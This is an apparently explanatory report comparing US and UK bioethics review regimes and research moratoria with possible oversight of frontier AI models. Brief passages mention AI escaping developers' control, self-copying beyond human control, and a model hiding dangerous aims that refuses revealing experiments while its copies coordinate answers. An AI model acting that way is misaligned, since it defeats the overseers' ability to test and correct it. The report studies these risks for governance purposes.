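# Institutional bioethics review as a model for frontier AI oversight

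## How biology reviews risky research, and what counts as constraining it

In institutional bioethics review, a committee or public authority examines biological and medical research and can refuse it or attach conditions. Boards that review research on people have operated since the 1950s, and US rules for recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources and put into a living cell) are nearly fifty years old. In September 2019, US federal registers listed 11,913 institutional review boards (IRBs), which must approve research on human subjects before it starts, and 1,362 institutional biosafety committees (IBCs), which review laboratory work with recombinant DNA and other biological hazards.

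Jordan (2019) gave those counts in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, which proposes a similar committee for AI, modeled mainly on the IBC. One design question Jordan raised was whether an AI board should have the power to stop research, as other review boards do. The same question now applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. How much biology's reviewers have achieved with their power is a separate question, and answering it requires being clear about who reviews what and what would count as an effect.

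### Four regimes and whom they protect

Human-subjects review protects the participant. In the United States it rests on a federal regulation called the Common Rule. The US health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a working copy of that regulation, requires an institutional review board (IRB) to find that a study minimizes risks to its subjects, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, and that subjects are selected fairly and will give informed consent. The rule barely addresses people outside the study, and it directs boards not to count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks they weigh.

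The recombinant DNA rules, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issues as guidelines, protect the laboratory and its neighbors. An investigator starts with the microbe's hazard, ranked in one of four risk groups, and considers what the experiment will do to the microbe. The investigator then proposes a containment level, from level 1 (ordinary laboratory practice) to level 4 (the most stringent barriers). For most of the riskier classes of experiment, the IBC must approve both the assessment and the level, and a few classes also need NIH's approval. Broader rules may soon replace these. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a policy covering biohazards in general, including unmodified microbes that cause disease in humans, and NIH took comments until October 19, 2026.

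Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait, and the disputed experiments make pathogens more transmissible or more harmful. The protected group is the whole public, which the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) describes as everyone who could fall ill or die from a pathogen with pandemic potential. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research it defines as dangerous and sends borderline projects to a new federal review body. In July 2026, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept projects that had already been flagged on hold until that body and the agencies' guidance were in place.

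Embryo research licensing, for which the United Kingdom is the standard example, protects the embryo's moral status. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 forbids anyone to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a license, apart from some handling of embryos for treatment, and no license can cover an embryo past 14 days of development. The rule cannot be protecting a future child, because researchers may never transfer a research embryo to a woman. People in the British debate call this moral status the embryo's "special status", a phrase from the title of the 2024 conference that BioNews covered in *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*.

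### The parts of a review regime

These regimes have different purposes but the same parts. The trigger is the rule that decides which work a reviewer must see. It can depend on the material, as with embryos, on who funds the work, or on a prediction, which is harder to apply. Under the gain-of-function policy, a researcher must decide before applying for federal funds whether a project could significantly harm society by producing any of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or a wider range of hosts. The researcher must attest to the answer in writing. An outcome counts if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". The institution certifies the answer, the funding agency checks it, and the federal body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year.

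The reviewer may be a local committee or a national authority. An IRB can belong to the institution whose research it judges, and the Common Rule requires only one member from outside. By contrast, a government minister appoints the chair and members of the UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), according to its *Standing orders* (2026). Timing covers when the reviewer decides and whether it reviews the work again later. The lever is the power that makes the decision binding, such as withholding funds, licensing or criminal law.

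Appeal is how an applicant can contest a decision. It need not be symmetrical. University officials, for example, may block a study that their IRB has approved but may not approve one it has refused. Disclosure covers what outsiders can learn about the decision, which affects how much anyone can later find out about the regime's effects.

| | Human-subjects review (US) | Recombinant DNA rules (US) | Gain-of-function review (US) | Embryo research licensing (UK) |
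|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Protects** | The participant | The laboratory and its neighbors | The whole population | The embryo's moral status |
| **Trigger** | Research on living people that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates | Recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA work at an institution with NIH support for such work | The researcher's written judgment that a project may have one of seven dangerous outcomes | Creation, keeping or use of a human embryo outside the body |
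| **Reviewer** | IRB of five or more, including a nonscientist and an outsider | IBC, plus NIH for a few classes | Institutional panel of five or more experts, then a single federal body | HFEA committee, after ethics approval, peer review and inspection |
| **Timing** | Before the start; then yearly or more often, with exceptions | For the riskier classes, before the new material enters a cell, virus or organism | Before federal funding; yearly checks afterwards | Before the start; licenses last up to three years |
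| **Lever** | Federal support depends on approval; the board can suspend a study | Loss of NIH funds, or NIH approval for every such project | Loss of federal funds; up to five years' ineligibility | Prison: up to two years for unlicensed work, ten for work no license can permit |
| **Appeal** | Written reasons and a chance to respond | Health department procedures for cuts in funding | None in the policy | Fresh decision by an appeals committee, then a court on points of law |
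| **Disclosure** | Records open to federal inspectors | Committee minutes online since June 2025 | Yearly public report on recommendations | Published committee minutes |
| **Text** | HHS | NIH | US government | 1990 Act |

The three American regimes apply mainly as conditions of funding, but they cover more than the funded work. NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* requires an institution that takes the agency's money for recombinant work to apply the guidelines to all its recombinant work, whoever pays for it. An institution that takes none is exempt. British embryo law has no such gap, because it binds everyone in the country.

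### Where review could enter the life of a frontier model

An AI lab, meaning a company that develops frontier models, first trains a model by running a learning algorithm over a very large body of text and other data, on thousands of specialized chips, for weeks or months. It then trains the model further to follow instructions, use tools and decline certain requests. Engineers test the model during and after training, partly for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer systems. Often the lab next deploys the model internally, which means its own staff use it for work such as writing code or research toward its successor. The lab then releases the model, either as a service that it runs on its own computers or as files that anyone can download and that the lab cannot recall. A reviewer could step in before training starts, during training to examine intermediate versions, before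 internal deployment, or before release. Outside testing just before release is called pre-release review. A reviewer could also return after release, when the lab changes the model or something goes wrong.

In biology, the main decision generally comes before the hazardous step. The closest counterpart for a frontier model is review before training, when the reviewer has only a plan and a forecast of what the model will be able to do. Review before release lets the reviewer examine the finished model, but by then the model is already exposed to theft and staff may have been using it for weeks.

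### What counts as constraint

A review regime constrains research if it causes at least one of four observable outcomes. Research stops when a project ends or never begins, and nobody does the same work elsewhere. It changes when the project goes ahead in another form, such as with a weakened virus or at a higher containment level. It is delayed when the same work happens later than it would have. It is displaced when the work moves to another country or funder, or continues under another label. Displacement constrains research in the place the work leaves, but the total risk may not fall, and it may rise if safeguards at the destination are weaker.

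A project usually has to be followed for some time to establish whether it stopped for good, resumed in a safer form, resumed unchanged or moved. When the US government paused funding for certain gain-of-function studies in 2014, an NIH institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions naming work it believed the pause covered, the Congressional Research Service reports. The letters are evidence that officials called a halt, but they don't establish what happened to each project afterward.

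Review can delay research even when no one refuses it. HFEA's *Applying for a research licence* gives a target of about four months for most applications that are complete and tells researchers to get approval from an independent ethics committee first. But HFEA's *Licence Committee minutes 14 January 2016* (2016) record that one center's ethics committee had initially advised it to wait for the license before seeking approval for its new experiments, so each reviewer was in effect sending the applicant to the other first.

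The share of applications that a reviewer refuses is the most obvious statistic, but it reveals little about how much review constrains research, partly because procedure alone keeps it low. An IRB can require changes as a condition of approval, so many studies it might have refused are modified instead. Under the Common Rule's expedited procedure for minimal-risk studies, the one or two members who handle a file can approve it or ask for changes, but only the full board can reject it. HFEA staff explain the committee's requirements to prospective applicants, so a hopeless project may well be dropped before an application is made, leaving no refusal on record.

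A larger distortion comes from proposals that nobody writes. Scientists know roughly what a committee will reject, and few will spend months preparing a case they expect to lose. A refusal rate near zero can therefore mean that the committee is weak, or that it is so strict that scientists don't submit anything it might refuse. But attributing all the missing work to the committee would overstate its effect, because some of that work would have been dropped anyway for lack of money or interest, or because a rival got there first.

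The refusal rate, the number of projects dropped or changed, and the effect of review can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose scientists in some field have ideas for 100 projects. They never submit fifteen because they expect a refusal. The committee refuses one of the other 85 and demands changes to four. Its refusal rate is about 1.2 percent, yet twenty projects were dropped or changed. If ten of the sixteen dropped projects would have run out of money anyway, review stopped six and changed four, so its true effect is ten projects.

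Measuring how much review constrains research thus means comparing what happened with what would have happened without review, and nobody can observe that counterfactual. Partial substitutes include comparing a field before and after a rule took effect, comparing two countries of which only one has the rule, and asking scientists which projects they gave up and why. None is fully satisfactory, because funding and research fashions shift at the same time as rules, countries differ in more than their laws, and people who resent a committee may overstate how much it hindered them. Even a sound estimate would measure constraint, not benefit, since a board that delays a harmless trial for a year has also constrained research.

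### Capture and bypass

Risky work can go ahead despite a review regime because the reviewer fails or because the work never reaches the reviewer. One way a reviewer fails is through capture, in which it comes to serve the interests of those it reviews. For example, a virology institute might bring in most of its university's research income. If the biosafety committee draws its members from the institute and from departments that share its money, it could come over the years to accept whatever containment level an investigator proposes. Every experiment would still have complete paperwork and formal approval.

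Bypass means doing the work outside review, by using private money, moving to another country, labelling the work differently or concealing it. For example, a virologist at a second university, where the committee is strict and independent, might expect it to refuse her experiment. She founds a company with private investors, rents a laboratory that receives no federal funds, and runs the experiment there. Because no committee saw the experiment, an investigator would find no review file, whereas in the first case they would find a complete file recording a bad decision.

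The two failures call for different remedies. Membership rules, disclosure and a second reviewer help guard against capture. The Common Rule bars IRB members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflict of interest. An IBC must currently get NIH's agreement before it lowers the containment level of any project. Under the August 2026 draft, the committee could decide alone for agents in risk group 2, which rarely cause serious disease (NIH, 2026). That would save time on low-hazard work but remove an outside check.

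How well a review system prevents bypass depends on how widely its criteria for review and its means of enforcement apply. A stricter committee can even make bypass more likely by giving researchers more reason to leave. The gain-of-function policy only "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funding to set up equivalent oversight, with a warning that failure to do so may affect their eligibility for federal money later. This gap is sizable. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

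## Ethics committees that review one project at a time

Human-subjects review is the oldest of the four regimes, and people who want oversight of AI often suggest it first. *Governing AI-Driven Health Research*, by Friesen, Douglas-Jones and colleagues, describes the IRB as "a familiar model of governance" for health research that uses AI. The boards have a long record, but there is very little evidence about how much harm they prevent, since most of it concerns how they work.

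### From Tuskegee to the Common Rule

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study of untreated syphilis in Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. The study involved 600 men, 399 of whom had the disease, according to CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*. The researchers told the men they were being treated for "bad blood" and never obtained informed consent. By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice, but the researchers did not offer it. In 1969 officials convened a panel made up almost entirely of physicians, which reviewed the study and advised continuing it. The study ended only in 1972, after an Associated Press story led the government to appoint another panel, which called the study "ethically unjustified".

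Congress responded with the *National Research Act* (1974), which required every institution seeking a federal health grant or contract for research on people to have an IRB. The Act also set up a temporary commission of eleven members, no more than five of whom could be researchers with experience of human subjects. Besides drafting ethical principles, the commission had to consider how to monitor the boards' performance and whether people needed protection in research that the health department did not regulate. Congress assigned the social implications of biomedical advances to a separate study, so from the beginning the boards were responsible for protecting research subjects and not for considering the effects on everyone else.

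The commission set out its principles in *The Belmont Report* (1979). Respect for persons leads to informed consent, beneficence to an assessment of risks and benefits, and justice to fair selection of subjects. The commission also held investigators and their institutions responsible for anticipating the risks of a particular project, and "members of the larger society" responsible for recognizing the longer-term risks that come with new knowledge.

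The health department's May 1974 regulation exempted no covered research, according to the National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language*. In 1981 the department eased the requirements for low-risk research. Other federal agencies adopted the core of its regulation in 1991 as the Common Rule.

### How a study goes through review

Suppose a psychologist with a federal grant wants to test whether talking to a chatbot every evening for eight weeks makes lonely adults less lonely. The Common Rule (*Protection of Human Subjects*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2017) applies only if her project is research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". Her project meets that definition, but a company that ran the same trial only to decide which version of its product to sell could argue that it was not doing research.

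The project must also involve human subjects. A human subject is a living person whom the investigator interacts with to obtain information about them, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. The lonely adults qualify, but the people who wrote the public web pages that a company used to train the chatbot generally do not, because what they published is not private.

Eight categories of human-subjects research are exempt, including ordinary classroom research, many surveys, taste tests and some work with existing records. One category covers harmless behavioral experiments, such as having adults play an online game, but they must be brief and unlikely to have a lasting adverse effect. Eight weeks of conversation meant to change how people feel would probably not qualify. The rule does not specify who decides whether a study is exempt, so each institution chooses who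 does.

The next possibility is expedited review, which doesn't require a meeting. Studies qualify if they fall into a category on a government list and pose no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of daily life or a routine medical examination. If the psychologist recruits people who have recently been depressed, her study will probably go to the full board.

A majority of the board's members, including at least one nonscientist, must attend the meeting, and a majority of those present must vote for approval. Besides applying the criteria on risk, selection and consent, members check whether the plan provides for safety monitoring and protects privacy. In this study, they might ask what happens when a participant tells the chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and who can read the transcripts. Participants who are vulnerable to pressure need additional safeguards.

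After approval, the psychologist needs the board's agreement to change the study, unless she is removing an immediate hazard. The board reviews the study at least once a year until only data analysis or routine follow-up remains. Under the revised rule, which most institutions had to follow from January 2019, studies eligible for expedited review usually don't need this yearly review. The board can also send someone to observe the research, and it can suspend a study that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm.

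Reviewing one project at a time assumes that each project has a written plan, a beginning and an end. Frontier models fit this format badly because their developers may keep training them after release, and users use them for purposes that were not in any plan.

### The harms a board leaves out

Under the Common Rule's clause on long-range effects, section 46.111(a)(2) of title 45, the psychologist's board should not count harms that come from applying her findings. The rule's example is "the possible effects of the research on public policy". If her study shows that chatbots relieve loneliness, companies may sell artificial companions to millions of people, some of whom may drift away from their friends. The board isn't supposed to weigh that risk, however likely it seems.

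The same paragraph places no such limit on benefits. The board weighs risks against "the importance of the knowledge that may reasonably be expected to result", so distant benefits of that knowledge can help a study win approval even though distant harms cannot count against it.

There is a good case for the clause. Without it, a local committee could block research because its members disliked the policies that the findings might support. A board of five or ten people picked to judge consent forms and clinical risk also has no special ability to forecast social change. The clause fits the division of labor in the 1974 Act and the Belmont Report, but the other half of that division never got a comparable reviewer. The commission was temporary, and the national bioethics commissions that followed it could advise but could not refuse a project.

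Most of what worries people about frontier AI falls outside the board's review, some of it because of this clause and some because no human subject is involved. Training a model on public text involves no participants, so the most consequential step in developing the model needs no IRB approval. If the lab then recruited 200 volunteers to test whether the model helps novices plan laboratory work with viruses, a board would look after the volunteers' consent, pay and privacy. It would not consider the chance that someone later uses the model to start an epidemic, because that poses no special risk to the volunteers. It would also leave out cyberattacks, mass unemployment, and the possibility that a model escapes its developers' control.

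An advisory document from the US Department of Health and Human Services uses the term "non-subjects" for people whom research exposes to risk without making them its subjects, including research staff and surrounding communities. When hundreds of millions of people may use an AI model, nearly everyone is a non-subject. The Common Rule requires institutions to report unanticipated problems that involve risks "to subjects or others", but these reports come after the problem has appeared.

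Reviewing projects one at a time creates another gap. A board judges each protocol separately and has no duty to add up risks across studies. Fifty projects could each advance a dangerous capability by a small, acceptable amount, and fifty boards could correctly approve them under their rules even if the combined risk were unacceptable.

### What review costs and what it prevents

The best evidence on how boards behave comes from researchers who had to send the same study to many of them. Green, Lowery and colleagues sought approval for one study at 43 sites of the US veterans' health system, and reported the results in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006). They had designed the study to qualify for expedited review, but only ten sites expedited it, while 31 sent it to the full board. One site exempted it, although it did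 not qualify for exemption, and one rejected it as too risky.

Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. Staff spent about 4,680 hours on the applications over 19 months, or about 109 hours per site. Three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, mostly to reword the consent form, and only 12 percent required any change of procedure or substance. Two boards insisted on provisions that increased the risk to participants.

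An observational study shows boards at their least useful because it has little danger for them to remove. A single health system may also not be typical. But all the boards applied the same federal rule to the same project. The rule lets a board choose full review even when it could use the shorter route, so the 31 boards that did this were allowed to, but the exemption and the rejection cannot both have been sound.

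In *Chat-IRB?*, Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the inconsistency to boards often having no searchable record of their past decisions. They also blame understaffing and, from their own experience, incomplete applications. They propose using language models to draw on a board's earlier files, screen applications and flag inconsistencies, with people still making the final decisions.

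Federal regulators chose a simpler remedy for duplicated review. Since January 2020, most federally funded studies involving several US institutions have had to rely on one IRB. This spares researchers from negotiating with 43 boards, but one board's mistake now applies at every site, and nobody sees what the other 42 would have decided.

Researchers know far less about the benefits. Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, found 43 empirical studies of American boards and concluded that researchers still needed to find out how effectively boards protect participants. Twelve years later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found that the two federal agencies in charge of IRBs had not assessed the boards' effectiveness, as a research group at the University of Pennsylvania notes. GAO's *Institutional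 Review Boards* (2023) recommended that the health department find ways to measure it, and the department agreed. The department's advisory committee took up the question that March, according to PRIM&R (2023), a professional body for people who work in research ethics. Almost half a century earlier, Congress had asked the 1974 commission for ways to evaluate the boards.

The harm that review boards prevent is hard to measure because federally funded research that needs a board has one, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Serious injuries are also rare enough that any comparison would have to be very large. Failures are easier to find than prevented deaths, which leave no comparable trace. In 2002, a 47-year-old man died in a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug after the IRB had failed to ensure that participants learned of serious known side effects.

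Defenders of the system can fairly reply that a lack of evidence for its benefits doesn't show that it has none. They can also point out that a federal agency that wanted to run the Tuskegee study today would need an IRB's approval, and no board could grant it without violating the requirements on consent, risk and fair selection. This argument is convincing for flagrant abuse, but it doesn't establish how much the boards themselves contributed to preventing it, because press exposure, lawsuits and changes in professional norms came in the same years.

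### Boards that charge for review

Independent boards, most of them companies, charge research sponsors for reviewing their studies. A board that refuses a study may lose the client, so these boards are the natural place to look for capture. They did 48 percent of reviews of investigational drug research in 2021, up from 25 percent in 2012, according to a summary by UAMS, a medical university in Arkansas, of the 2023 inquiry. Mergers have left a handful of boards with much of that work.

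GAO had tested such boards in an undercover investigation that began in January 2008. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress how his investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical license, and a product to help women heal after surgery. The product matched several of the government's published examples of "significant risk" devices. The investigators sent the protocol to three independent boards, chosen because their initial paperwork looked less burdensome than other boards'.

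Two boards raised such detailed objections that the investigators gave up seeking approval. One asked for the results of animal tests that the protocol mentioned but that had never taken place. An employee there later called the protocol "junk", and a member of the other board called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board approved it unanimously after minor edits and described it in the minutes as "probably very safe". Nobody there had checked the false claim that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the device for sale.

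The third board was Coast IRB, of Colorado Springs. In April 2009, Coast agreed to stop reviewing new studies under the FDA's authority and to halt enrollment in ongoing ones (Koustas, 2009, *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*). It closed soon afterward.

The investigators also created a fake IRB, which had only a mailbox as its office and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a protocol, asking to add a clinic to ongoing trials that involved invasive surgery. The research was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product, so the fake board could have approved the new site without registering with any federal agency. The health department registered the board and accepted the fake device company's written assurance that the company would follow the rules. Officials told Kutz that they did not check whether such submissions were factual.

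Three boards are too few to estimate how often independent boards fail, and carelessness could explain Coast's decision just as well as capture. The more general weakness is that a sponsor can choose its reviewer. The Common Rule does not require an applicant to tell a board that another has already refused the study. If each board independently had a one-in-three chance of approving a bad protocol, a sponsor willing to try three would get it approved about 70 percent of the time.

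The independent boards have a reasonable defense. Two of the three did their job well, and Coast's collapse shows that a reputation for lax review can ruin a board. University boards also have conflicts of interest, because universities gain money and prestige from the studies they host. Relias Media's *Does Current IRB System Ensure Ethical Research?* cites a 2023 paper that treats such conflicts as a threat to IRBs in general, not only commercial ones.

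But a board's mistakes hurt its reputation only if someone discovers them, and in this case that took an undercover federal operation. Routine inspections are rare. GAO found that the health department oversees about 2,300 US-based boards. One of the department's agencies aims for only three or four routine inspections a year, so it would need more than 500 years to visit each board once, although the FDA also carries out inspections. Private auditors paid by AI labs would face the same temptation to please their clients and would need much closer supervision than these boards receive.

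### Facebook's experiment on its users

The 1974 commission had to study the gap for private research. The *Human Research Subject Protections Act of 2000* would have extended the Common Rule to all human subjects, whoever paid for the research, but Congress did not pass it.

An experiment on Facebook made the gap famous in 2014. *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) described how the company had altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for one week in January 2012, withholding some emotionally positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. The researchers then counted emotional words in the users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, with differences of around a tenth of a percentage point or less.

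The researchers did not ask users to consent to the experiment, and instead treated acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent. Two of the researchers had ties to Cornell University, whose IRB decided that the project fell outside its program because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent, but acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

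No one hid the experiment or broke a rule to avoid full review. The company carried out the intervention, the academics worked on the results, and neither activity triggered a full review. It is less clear whether review would have stopped the experiment. In *Misjudgements Will Drive Social Trials Underground* (2014), the bioethicist Michelle Meyer and colleagues argued that an IRB could have approved it, since the risk was low and the rules allow boards to waive consent in some circumstances. They also warned that the outcry would lead companies to keep running such experiments but stop publishing them. Later that year, Facebook set up an internal review process for research, staffed by its own employees.

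### Versions for AI

Stanford University has tried to fill the gap left by the long-range-effects clause. Its Ethics and Society Review examines what AI research might do to society, and researchers cannot receive money from one of the university's main AI grant programs until they complete it. Applicants write a short statement describing their project's risks to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of faculty from different fields reads the statement and may ask for changes or a conversation before the grant program releases the money.

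Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), who designed the process, reported on its first year in *Ethics and Society Review*. The panel reviewed 41 proposals and most often raised concerns about harms to minority groups, research plans that left out affected people, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. In surveys and interviews, 58 percent of the researchers felt the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

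These results are encouraging for a light procedure, but they come from the researchers' own accounts, with no comparison group, and applicants have some reason to speak well of a panel whose approval they need for a grant. The pilot does show that a committee can discuss long-range harms without halting research. Making grants conditional on review would not work on an AI lab that pays for its models with revenue and investors' money.

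Jordan's 2019 design would go further. Each institution would have a committee of at least seven people, including AI specialists and someone from outside, plus a member to speak "for" AI as its abilities grow. Jordan sorts AI systems into four risk groups, an approach borrowed from biosafety committees. Group 1 includes software that adapts a game to its player, and group 4 includes superintelligent systems that could copy themselves beyond human control. Projects in groups 3 and 4 would generally also go to a federal committee. A public registry would list projects, as registries already do for clinical trials.

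Jordan's grouping works best for systems with one purpose. It puts autocorrect in group 2 because it may weaken people's grammar, and systems that form emotional bonds with people in group 3. A single frontier model can do both. A committee would have to classify it by its most dangerous use, including uses nobody has yet discovered, or classify every use separately.

Universities have mostly adapted the committees they already have. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop that Oxford held in March 2024 for researchers and members of its ethics committees. The participants thought the existing structures were a good basis to build on. They suggested a list of AI experts whom committees could consult, and periodic reviews, because the best technique for a study may change between approval and the start of work. Some feared that committees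 would be too strict with a project merely because it used AI. Oxford's central ethics committee helped organize the workshop, which made a proposal to replace the system unlikely.

Machine-learning conferences apply a lighter check after the research is finished. NeurIPS, one of the largest, requires authors to complete a checklist with each paper. In one item, they report whether the paper describes the risks to study participants, whether the researchers disclosed those risks, and whether an IRB or its equivalent approved the work. They may also answer that the item does not apply. A company that doesn't submit a paper doesn't have to complete the checklist.

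It can also be unclear who counts as a participant. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) examines the status of people whom researchers pay online to write or label data. Whether these workers are human subjects depends partly on whether the researchers study the workers themselves or only use what they produce. The paper also identifies a loophole in which one team collects the data and another analyzes it later as a separate study, so neither project receives full review. Facebook and Cornell had divided their work in much the same way.

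AI labs have built internal committees that consider large-scale harm. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives this task to a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, which reviews evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* left the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council led by company executives.

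AI labs' internal committees can review more than an IRB can, since they can examine the model itself and may consider harm to anyone, but they are less independent. Under the Common Rule, a university president cannot approve a study that the IRB has refused, whereas OpenAI's leaders can overrule their advisory group. The Common Rule also requires an IRB to have a member from outside the institution, but no law requires a lab to include one on its internal committee.

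A company can also bypass its internal committee. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review major releases. Kevin Roose (2024) reported in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (*New York Times*) that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first disputed the account and then confirmed it.

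A more speculative proposal would return the IRB to its original purpose of protecting research subjects, but with AI systems as the subjects. Researchers routinely deceive models, alter their internal states and place them in distressing scenarios to learn how they behave. If some AI systems can be harmed in a way that matters morally, those experiments might need review by an ethics committee, which could be a voluntary body inside a lab. The committee might require automatic monitoring for signs of distress and have researchers tell a model afterward that a frightening scenario was not real.

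Consent is the difficult part, because a model hiding dangerous aims would have every reason to refuse the experiments most likely to expose them. One suggested compromise is a refusal budget, which would let a model decline perhaps 1 percent of experiments. Another is to ask many copies of the model and drop an experiment if enough of them refuse, although copies with hidden aims might coordinate their answers. A complete ban on deception would prevent many safety tests from working. Human-subjects review boards have faced the same problem in psychology, where they sometimes allow researchers to mislead participants and tell them the truth afterward.

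## Moratoria

A moratorium halts a whole class of work, the good projects along with the bad, until a stated condition is met. It can therefore stop a line of research in which each study looks acceptable by itself, which an IRB cannot do because it judges one project at a time. Biologists and governments have tried moratoria several times since 1974, and since 2023 people inside and outside AI labs have proposed them for frontier models.

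### Agreements, funding suspensions and bans

In a voluntary moratorium, researchers agree to hold off on certain work, and nobody can punish those who carry on. It lasts only if almost everyone able to do the work joins and trusts the others to comply. A laboratory that breaks the agreement gains a lead, and its rivals then have less reason to wait.

A funding suspension doesn't need the researchers' consent, because the funder can stop paying. It halts a field only if the funder pays for most of the work, since researchers with other money can continue. The funder's staff must also be able and willing to identify the grants the suspension covers.

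A legal ban also covers privately funded work. It needs a definition that a court can apply, a way to detect violations, and penalties that would deter someone who expects fame or profit. It applies only within the country that passes it. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research is such a ban, but it is not a moratorium, because Parliament set no condition for ending it.

### The Berg letter of 1974

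The first halt began with an experiment that Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned in 1971. She intended to put genes from SV40, a monkey tumor virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Robert Pollack, who taught Mertz on a summer course, urged Berg to stop the work. Mertz gave up the project, and Berg later held off on it too.

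Their restraint did not stop others. In 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to clone animal DNA in bacteria. Other scientists soon asked for plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry foreign genes into a bacterium. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some planned the same kind of tumor-virus experiment Berg had given up.

Berg then chaired a committee for the National Academy of Sciences. Its eleven members included Cohen and Boyer, who had developed the new methods. On July 26, 1974, the committee published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg et al., 1974), which asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, including new combinations of resistance. The other would join DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to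 DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria.

The committee did not ask scientists to stop any other experiments, but it wanted them to think carefully before putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, as Morrow had done. It admitted that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. The halt was to last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and had resolved some of the open questions. The committee called for an international meeting early the next year to discuss those questions.

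The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the halt as "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for an AI safety institute, also found universal compliance. "Universal" can only mean that no violation came to light, because nobody inspected laboratories and no one seems to have counted those that stopped. The halt ended after seven months, in February 1975, when the meeting at Asilomar in California replaced it with graded safety rules.

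### Bird flu in 2012

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. Research on how easily natural strains spread could continue.

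The 60-day pause lasted a year, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. In January 2013, the researchers declared it over in countries that had settled their safety rules. Those who depended on US funding had to wait a little longer because the government had not yet decided on its conditions.

No signer is known to have broken the pause, but the two leading teams had already made their viruses and written up the results, so it delayed only their next experiments.

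### The US funding pause of 2014 to 2017

The White House called the next halt on October 17, 2014, after a series of unrelated safety lapses at government laboratories. It stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better able to spread among mammals through the air. Newsday reported that the government, in the same announcement, also asked everyone already doing such work, "federally funded or not", to observe a voluntary moratorium.

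The pause generally did not cover naturally occurring viruses, and an agency head could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. The announcement left many researchers "unsure of how to proceed", according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. NIH clarified the status of some researchers' work in 18 letters to 14 institutions, and later let several of the flagged projects resume as exceptions.

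When the pause began, NIH said it would observe it until a broad deliberative process was complete (CenterWatch, *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*). The process took more than three years. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the pause ended that December, when the health department adopted a review procedure for the riskiest projects.

The best-known dispute concerns work that continued during the pause. According to the Congressional Research Service, researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, working under an NIH grant to the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance, put spike proteins from eight coronaviruses into a bat coronavirus. Spike proteins help a virus attach to cells, and the altered virus could infect human cells. NIH concluded that the project fell outside the pause. Defenders of that decision argue that the original virus could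 already infect human cells, so the experiment did not make it more transmissible.

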